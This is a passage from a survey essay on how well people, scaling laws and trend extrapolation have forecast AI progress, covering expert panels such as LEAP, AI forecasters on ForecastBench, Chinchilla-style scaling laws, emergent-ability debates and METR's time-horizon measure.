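All five benchmark forecasts were closer to the actual results than a forecast of no change would have been, even when the starting values include o3. Two were almost exact, though the RE-Bench result came from a model that evaluators had tested on only five of the seven tasks. Stronger models may have scored higher.

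The misses had different causes. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters correctly reasoned that companies were training their models for this sort of task and that scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling, but scores stopped a little short. On Cybench, many forecasters did not extend the existing trend. Some also thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny. This mistake about disclosure made their forecasts of the published score too low.

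The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and part of that error was avoidable. The survey gave respondents an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, although the three companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated number explains only about a fifth of the error. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a single year, which few people expected.

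Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so the group's belief in fast progress doesn't seem to explain its good benchmark forecasts. The shorter range of the questions and the results the organisers supplied probably helped. Forecasters could also see how reasoning models had just affected the scores.

### The standing panel

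FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) combines nearly all of the proposed improvements. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that LEAP began in June 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its organisers supply past data with each question, write detailed resolution rules, and tie part of participants' pay to accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each monthly survey, and the median superforecaster 90.

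But the panel's early benchmark forecasts were much too low. In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The score was 94% by September 2026, though the correction of faulty problems that year may have raised it somewhat. Todd notes that by the end of 2025, before the correction, AI had already reached 40%, the score the median AI Digest respondent had predicted about a year earlier.

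Scores on a coding benchmark rose even faster. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest questions. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the median forecast.

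That score is uncertain because, as a reader pointed out below FRI's article, the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model with that result could plausibly have a long-run success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62%. The reader added that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three, so the improvement to five was smaller than it looks from the percentages. The experts' forecasts were probably still too low, since Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025.

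FRI ran a survey on time horizons from 20 April to 11 May 2026. At the time, the best model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

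The panel's answers also imply a sudden slowdown. The median expert expected an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, within eight months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the same group's median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which spreads another 1.2 doublings over three or four years. Probably few panellists compared the two answers, as with the mathematics dates in the surveys of AI researchers, though a panellist might have good reasons to expect progress to slow to about a fifth of its pace from 2027.

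Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose on a ten-point scale, by 0.20 points for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. They gave 2028 for the eight-hour time horizon, while the experts gave 2030. Both groups put an 80% chance on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. FRI's definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If panellists do agree, the median superforecaster expects it to happen in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier scores, but they also saw the same news as everyone else, so we can't conclude from the change that scoring works.

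Public questions and methods helped outsiders find one mistake. FRI had asked panellists what share of the panel would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid in 2030. It then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the experts' probability of rapid progress. The two figures need not match, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. After commenters explained the problem, FRI revised the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, according to a comment on the announcement. Weak institutions would leave this sort of error uncorrected, but outside review led to a correction within weeks.

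### Biological risk

In two exercises, forecasters underestimated how soon AI could help people cause biological harm. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. OpenAI did raise it that year. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, "high" meant that a model either helped an expert develop a novel threat or gave someone with only basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known one. Many respondents considered the first condition and thought it unlikely. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but underestimated the second condition, which was enough on its own.

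Respondents did better on OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously, giving probabilities of 60% and 65% to increases that both happened. Their average Brier score across the three ratings was 0.26, about what they would have scored by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category from its own framework in April 2025.

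The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) studied the same subject in more depth with 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. The participants estimated that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times more likely. Nobody can check that estimate against events soon, but the participants also forecast when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most experts expected this after 2030, but the institute found that AI had done so in early 2025.

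The five-year error became apparent within months, so part of it came from the experts misjudging what existing models could already do, or very nearly do. Testing the newest models before asking for forecasts would have reduced the error, which makes this miss better evidence of institutional weakness than most of the benchmark misses. It also matters more, because governments and companies set safeguards according to when they expect such abilities to arrive.

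### Many questions, few independent surprises

The five exercises contain well over a hundred resolved questions, but errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated, so the questions provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. The clearest example is the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. In the AI Digest table, o3 alone raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 72%. A forecaster who had not foreseen the training method behind these models would have been wrong about both benchmarks. However, o3 hardly changed the score on RE-Bench.

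A standard formula gives the size of the problem. If n forecast errors are equally variable and each pair has correlation ρ, they carry as much information about a forecaster's average error as

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent errors. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is only 1.9. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but Epoch AI notes that models' scores on these benchmarks are quite strongly correlated, so the true figure is unlikely to be near zero.

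In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. How strongly the results favour the experts depends on whether the outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. If one underlying surprise produced all four, the evidence would be closer to that from a single question, which favours the experts by between two and four to one.

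The timing of resolution also biases the results. A question about when something will happen can resolve early only if it happens early. FRI's results include the question about AI winning olympiad gold because AI won it by 2025. If AI had failed, the question would have stayed open, and superforecasters would not yet have received credit for their doubts. The three benchmark questions had a fixed date, so this bias doesn't affect them.

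Todd concludes that the leaders of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026, and were only slightly too optimistic. They may have known about unreleased models, or they may always predict fast progress, which would make any forecaster look accurate when progress happened to speed up.

Even after these discounts, chance does not explain the whole record well. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. These misses had at least partly different causes, since language models' first jump on MATH came more than two years before reasoning models. A few separate surprises in the same direction are better evidence of bias than a single surprise that affects dozens of questions.

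### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters, at least on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tests them with ForecastBench, a benchmark that asks about future events so that no model can have seen the answers in training. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes two types of question. "Dataset" questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. FRI adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty because humans and AI systems have not all answered the same questions.

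In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a system built from language models had results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on the benchmark. By July 2026 several systems on the public leaderboard had reached that level. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* treats these results as evidence of a tie rather than an AI lead.

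People could have correctly forecast when LLMs would match human superforecasters by extrapolating the linear trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that models had improved by 0.015 points in a year and were 0.017 points behind. It projected a tie in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute reported a likely tie in July 2026, about four months before the central date.

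The human baseline is also weak. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which recruits superforecasters, has an interest in the result, but its objections have some merit. Its paper *Not So Fast* argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, depend more on data than on judgement. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices supplied to it, so the model may have mostly copied them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entrants, including the superforecasters' median, and found none that reliably beat the price it had been given. On these market questions, neither humans nor AI systems have shown that they add much to the market's own forecast.

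Metaculus ran a more direct comparison in early 2026. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of AI systems answered the same questions over the same months. In its *FutureEval spring results*, Metaculus reported that the professionals outscored a team of the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

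Much less is known about how well AI systems forecast AI progress. The closest evidence is about science in general. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions and asked six models to answer them. The models were good at choosing which of four technical approaches would succeed, and the best was right 79% of the time. But when asked whether a stated advance would happen by a given date, all six scored close to 50%, below the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no". Letting the models search for older research improved their answers but didn't close the gap.

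The models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and almost three years for the older GPT-4o. The researchers asked only about advances that had happened by March 2026. This excluded anything that took longer than expected, so even an unbiased forecaster would have seemed to predict dates that were too late. The models might well also have picked up the human habit of underestimating progress from the writing they learned from. A fairer test would ask AI systems the LEAP panel's questions before the outcomes are known, and score people and AI systems on the same questions.

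## Experiments on predicting performance from training compute

Survey respondents and tournament forecasters rely mostly on judgement, sometimes helped by a trend line. A developer planning a large model can also run an experiment by training a series of small models in the same way, measuring how they improve as training compute grows, and extending the curve. This works well for predicting the large model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, but is much less reliable for predicting the test scores that most capability forecasts are about. Researchers now understand much of the reason.

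### Predicting the loss of a large model from small ones

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating the loss to the model's size, data or compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

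L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss after training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because a writer's next word can't always be predicted. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A, B, α and β are positive constants, so both terms shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about 6ND operations, which links the formula to compute.

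Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, recorded each model's final loss, and found the five constants that best fitted the results. With these constants, the formula can predict a planned model's loss from its N and D. The table shows predictions for a small model and two large ones, using the corrected constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues published in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

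| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla to test a prediction. Their small training runs implied that Gopher, an existing model, was too large for its compute budget, and that a model a quarter of the size would do better if trained on about four times as much text. Chinchilla did do better, scoring 67.5% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula puts the two models' losses only about 0.03 apart, so a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in test scores.

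Researchers have made mistakes even with this relatively easy quantity. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended that developers with ten times the compute use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that the earlier team kept the same for every model, which made training on less text look worse than it was. By then, developers had trained several very large models on too little text.

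Hoffmann's original constants were also wrong, because the fitting program stopped too early and the paper rounded the results too coarsely. The constants implied an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the paper's two other methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained at about that ratio. Besiroglu's team found the cause two years later, after reconstructing the data from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They also noticed that error ranges as narrow as the reported ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. A reviewer could have seen the mismatch between 70 and 20, and published data would have made the rest easy to check, so this error is better evidence of weak institutions than of technical difficulty. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later examined another inconsistency, in how Hoffmann's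 paper counted parameters, and found that it hardly changed the constants.

### What OpenAI predicted before GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of the method. OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

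OpenAI also predicted something closer to a capability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model writes short functions in the language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted the following formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−mean[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants, so the average pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

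This forecast was made in advance and checked against the outcome, but it covered a favourable case. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the formula applies only to problems that every model in the series solves at least occasionally, but small models completely lack many of the capabilities that forecasters most want to predict.

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge past bets by their odds, not their outcomes. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did well, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted the wrong direction. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for more capabilities before future training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Outsiders cannot repeat the GPT-4 exercise because OpenAI did not disclose the model's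 size or training compute.

### Why a smooth loss does not give a predictable score

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a large body of text, but a test score depends on a few tokens, such as those in the line of a proof where the argument either works or fails. A model can improve a lot on those tokens while its average loss hardly changes.

Scoring then distorts the improvement. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰:

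| Success rate of each step | Success rate of the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The model's success rate on each step could rise steadily from 0.50 to 0.70 while its score stayed close to zero. The score would then climb from 11% to 60% as the success rate per step rose from 0.80 to 0.95. A forecaster who expected 0.90 per step when the true rate was 0.95 would be off by five points per step but 25 points on the score. Taking logarithms removes this distortion because log(p¹⁰) equals 10 × log(p), which helps explain why OpenAI worked with the logarithm of the pass rate. The example shows only the general shape, since real steps are not independent and a model that corrects its own mistakes can do better than p¹⁰.

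Multiple-choice tests have no chain of steps, but their scores are hard to predict too. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found out why by measuring, at each stage in the calculation of a score, how closely the result on each question tracked training compute. They used five model families and a dozen well-known benchmarks.

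The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. On a benchmark of school science questions, this value had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The evaluator then discards everything except the listed answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. After this step, the correlation was that high for only about 40% of the questions. Finally, the evaluator marks the model right if the correct answer has the highest probability of those listed, which weakened the relationship further.

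Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model is marked right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, it is marked wrong. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so a forecaster who predicts that loss perfectly still cannot determine the score.

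Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because moving probability between two wrong answers changes the score only when one of them was nearly as probable as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models tend to give more probability to both the correct answer and the listed wrong answers. But for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong answer to each question, but had not yet shown that these trends can be extrapolated.

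### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first debated this problem under the name "emergent abilities". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. They listed 137 examples, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate. The claim worried people concerned with safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

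In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their evidence that scores requiring an exactly correct answer jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Small tests strengthen the illusion. On a test with 50 questions, a model that can solve 2% of such questions gets none right 36% of the time, and one that can solve 4% still gets none right 13% of the time, so ability can double with no change in the score.

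*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that smooth measures do not remove every jump in performance. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, and this held for every measure tested. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed equally well, as long as they had the same training text and design.

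Later work supports part of each side's argument. A sudden rise in a score does not show that anything sudden happened inside the model, and a smoother measure often reveals earlier progress. But smoother measures have not made the scores themselves predictable. Schaeffer's own 2024 study found that the Brier score, one of these smoother measures, did little to restore the link with compute. Forecasters also still need to predict all-or-nothing results, because those are usually what people care about. A program that is 95% correct, for example, may not run. If an ability depends on a loss threshold, forecasters need to know that threshold to predict when a model will cross it, and they usually learn it from the first model to do so.

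As compute grows, scores on most benchmarks follow an S-curve that is flat near zero, then steep, then flat again near the ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such curves to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They note that forecasting is especially hard before the steep part begins. They also think their method makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, because most scores so far are near the floor. This may be one reason forecasts for new benchmarks have so often been too low.

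### How many tasks follow a law

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good results. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up mattered too. When Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, three showed clearly different trends between the teams. On one test of common sense, scores improved steadily in one team's experiments and moved up and down in the other's, perhaps partly because the teams had offered the models different numbers of answer choices. Some of the apparent irregularity came from limited data. One reading test seemed to have no trend because the models tested were too similar,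 but a trend appeared across a wider range of models.

A team that controls the whole experiment can do much better. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to compute:

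−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The team fitted the formula to smaller models and then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula with more constants had a slightly higher average error of 2.5 points. Predicting the loss first and then converting it to a score also did worse, because the errors of the two stages added up.

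These errors are small enough for the predictions to be useful, but the conditions made prediction easier. Every model in the main test had the same mix of training text and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and when fitting the curves, the team left out models that scored within five points of guessing. The test also extrapolated only 6.7 times beyond the data, compared with 1,000 times for OpenAI's coding prediction. Together the two studies suggest that much of the irregularity comes from differences in how people train and test models, which a developer can hold constant within one project but a forecaster comparing rival companies' models can't.

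### What post-training does to the scores

The Apple experiments measured models straight after the first stage of training. People mostly use models that have also gone through post-training, and two models built on the same base, with the same first-stage compute, can then score very differently. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore asked how well a model with a given amount of first-stage compute could score after good post-training. They collected results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that only the top 2% of models at each level of compute should exceed:

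q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest score, H is the height of the rise, and a and b set where the rise happens and how steep it is. For a model with 10²⁴ operations of first-stage compute, the curves give scores of 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

To test whether the curves held for newer models, the team fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, more than the intended 2% of new models scored above the curve, at least in the earliest comparison, which suggests that the score achievable with a given amount of compute was rising.

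Across all six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. These are errors in the share of models, not in the scores, so they can't be compared with Apple's. On a second measure, which reflects how far scores fall from the line, the compute-based curve had about a fifth less error than the flat line. Knowing the compute helped, but less than the smoothness of the loss might suggest. The team tested the curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, while a forecast of the next frontier model usually has to go beyond them.

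Post-training matters far more for some abilities than for others. Base models score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, where much of the final score comes from post-training. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best scores that models with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start of their data, in 2022, and at the end, in early 2026. The estimate rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems.

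Some of that gain came from better and longer first-stage training, since the team held the number of parameters fixed but not the compute. But no formula based on size alone could have predicted a rise from 3% to 94% in models of the same size. The reasoning models that surprised tournament forecasters in late 2024 came from a change in post-training, and a scaling law fitted to older models can't predict such a change. Zhang and colleagues note that a new training method would show up as more models than expected above the curve. Forecasters could detect the change this way only after developers had released the models.

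### Where research is reducing the error

Small experiments can be unreliable partly because of poor technique. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as how much the model adjusts after each batch of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are very sensitive to these choices and large ones much less so. When the team tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not see a scaling law. It appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. With enough tuning, even models with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single chip, gave useful results. Researchers who concluded that small models were unreliable may often not have tuned them enough.

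Extending the curve a long way is still risky. Lourie and colleagues predicted successfully across about a factor of ten in model size, but over longer distances their estimates of E, the loss that remains at any scale, varied widely from sample to sample. To measure how much this kind of uncertainty can matter, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard method's curve. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, these curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in how much compute they predicted a model would need to reach the same loss.

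Part of that disagreement reflects imperfect fitting, but better fitting does not remove it. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. These large factors correspond to small differences in loss, because the curve is nearly flat at this scale. Under the formula with Besiroglu's constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.05 would take roughly nine times the compute. But small errors in the loss can still spoil a forecast of scores, since a gap of about 0.03 separated Chinchilla from Gopher, along with seven points on MMLU. OpenAI's accurate prediction for GPT-4 shows that a long extrapolation can succeed, though one success is little evidence of how often it will. Mlodozeniec and Frei provide an algorithm that finds the whole range of predictions consistent with a good fit, so forecasters no longer have a good reason to publish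 only a single line.

Other researchers have looked for a better predictor of performance than loss on general text. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions to hard problems and measured how well the models predicted each token, with extra weight on the tokens that seemed most informative. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step, so this measure can reveal progress while the model's score is still zero.

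The team tested the idea on 18 reasoning models and six difficult benchmarks. They ranked the models by their new measures and compared the ranking with the actual scores. The correlation was 0.81 for the new measures and 0.36 for the ordinary loss, where 1 is a perfect match. In a separate test, the team used early stages of a training run to predict accuracy at up to 18 times more compute, with about half the error of existing methods. The method needs worked solutions, and for the ranking it also needs scores on related tasks. Ranking existing models is also easier than predicting the score of a model that nobody has trained.

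Researchers are therefore getting better at predicting scores from the loss or a similar measure. For models trained in a similar way, they can now predict scores to within a few points over modest increases in compute. The effects of changes in training method are much harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues found that the loss is a reliable guide to ability only while the training data stay the same, and frontier developers keep changing both their data and their post-training. A developer can test a new method on small models first to get early evidence of its effects. Outsiders usually see those effects only when the finished model is released, so a jump that was fairly predictable to the developer can completely surprise everyone else.

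## Extrapolating benchmark scores and time horizons

Forecasters outside the company that trains a model can't run small experiments on it, but they can plot the scores of released models by release date and extend the trend. This takes no theory of why AI improves, but forecasters have to decide which models to include, how far back to start and what scale to use. Any of these choices can change the forecast severalfold.

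### Why the scale matters

The simplest trend is a straight line, y = a + bt, where t is the date, y is the measure of performance, and a and b are constants. The forecaster chooses a and b to fit the past data, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences between the line and the data, and then reads off the line's value at a future date.

Percentages are a poor choice for y because benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve, so a slow rise near zero often comes just before a fast one. The log-odds scale straightens the curve:

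log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the score as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower scores have negative log-odds.

| Rise in score | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Size of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | −3.892 | −3.178 | 0.714 |
| 10% to 12% | −2.197 | −1.992 | 0.205 |
| 10% to 20% | −2.197 | −1.386 | 0.811 |
| 90% to 95% | 2.197 | 2.944 | 0.747 |

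On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is almost as large as one from 10% to 20%, and three and a half times as large as one from 10% to 12%. Halving the failure rate near 100% success is about as large a change as doubling the success rate near 0%.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A straight line through the percentages adds two points every six months and gives 12% after two more years. A straight line through the log-odds multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by 2.04 every six months and gives 8%, 15%, 26% and then 42% over the same two years. The two forecasts end up 30 points apart. Todd blamed some of his overly slow forecasts on extending percentages in a straight line. He says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

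The right scale does not help much if the starting point is misleading. At the end of 2024 the best score on FrontierMath was 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's newly announced o3. A year later it was 40.7%. Extending those figures by another year gives four different forecasts for the end of 2026:

| Score at the end of 2024 | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (without o3) | 79% | 96% |
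| 24% (with o3) | 57% | 60% |

AI had reached 94% by September 2026, partly because faulty problems were corrected that year. The choice of starting point mattered more here than the choice of scale, and nothing in the 2025 data showed which starting point to use. A trend line through two points depends heavily on each of them, which is one reason forecasters want longer series. Most benchmarks can't provide them, because models go from failing almost every question to answering almost all of them correctly within a few years.

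### How METR measures a time horizon

METR designed a measure, the time horizon, that has no ceiling at 100%. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a program, took a person a few seconds. A typical one-hour task was to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

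METR first timed people on the tasks. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, though its researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands on a computer.

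Next, METR fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. A slightly rearranged version of its formula is

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, h was 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, which implies that β was close to 1. On that curve, the model would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks.

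The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, and is not 50% on each one, as people often assume. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

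The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of h against each model's release date. If the slope of the line is b, the doubling time is ln(2)/b. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar. In March 2025, time horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, but they doubled almost exactly as fast, every 213 days. On that trend, models reach any given task length about 16 months later at 80% success than at 50%. Marcus is right that nobody knows whether the same holds at 95% or 99%. METR says that measuring such high success rates would require many more tasks.

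### A projection from March 2025 to November 2026

The published trend can now be compared with later results. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Twenty months later, a seven-month doubling time gives

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The projection was therefore too low by a factor of almost four. Even the fastest doubling time in the confidence interval, 171 days, gives a horizon of only 12 hours. The interval accounted for chance in which tasks METR used and how each attempt went, but not for a change in the pace of progress. Kwa and colleagues had warned that real forecasts would have larger errors than their simple extrapolation.

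METR also published doubling times calculated from other sets of models. The table shows the time horizon each one implies for November 2026, starting from one hour in March 2025.

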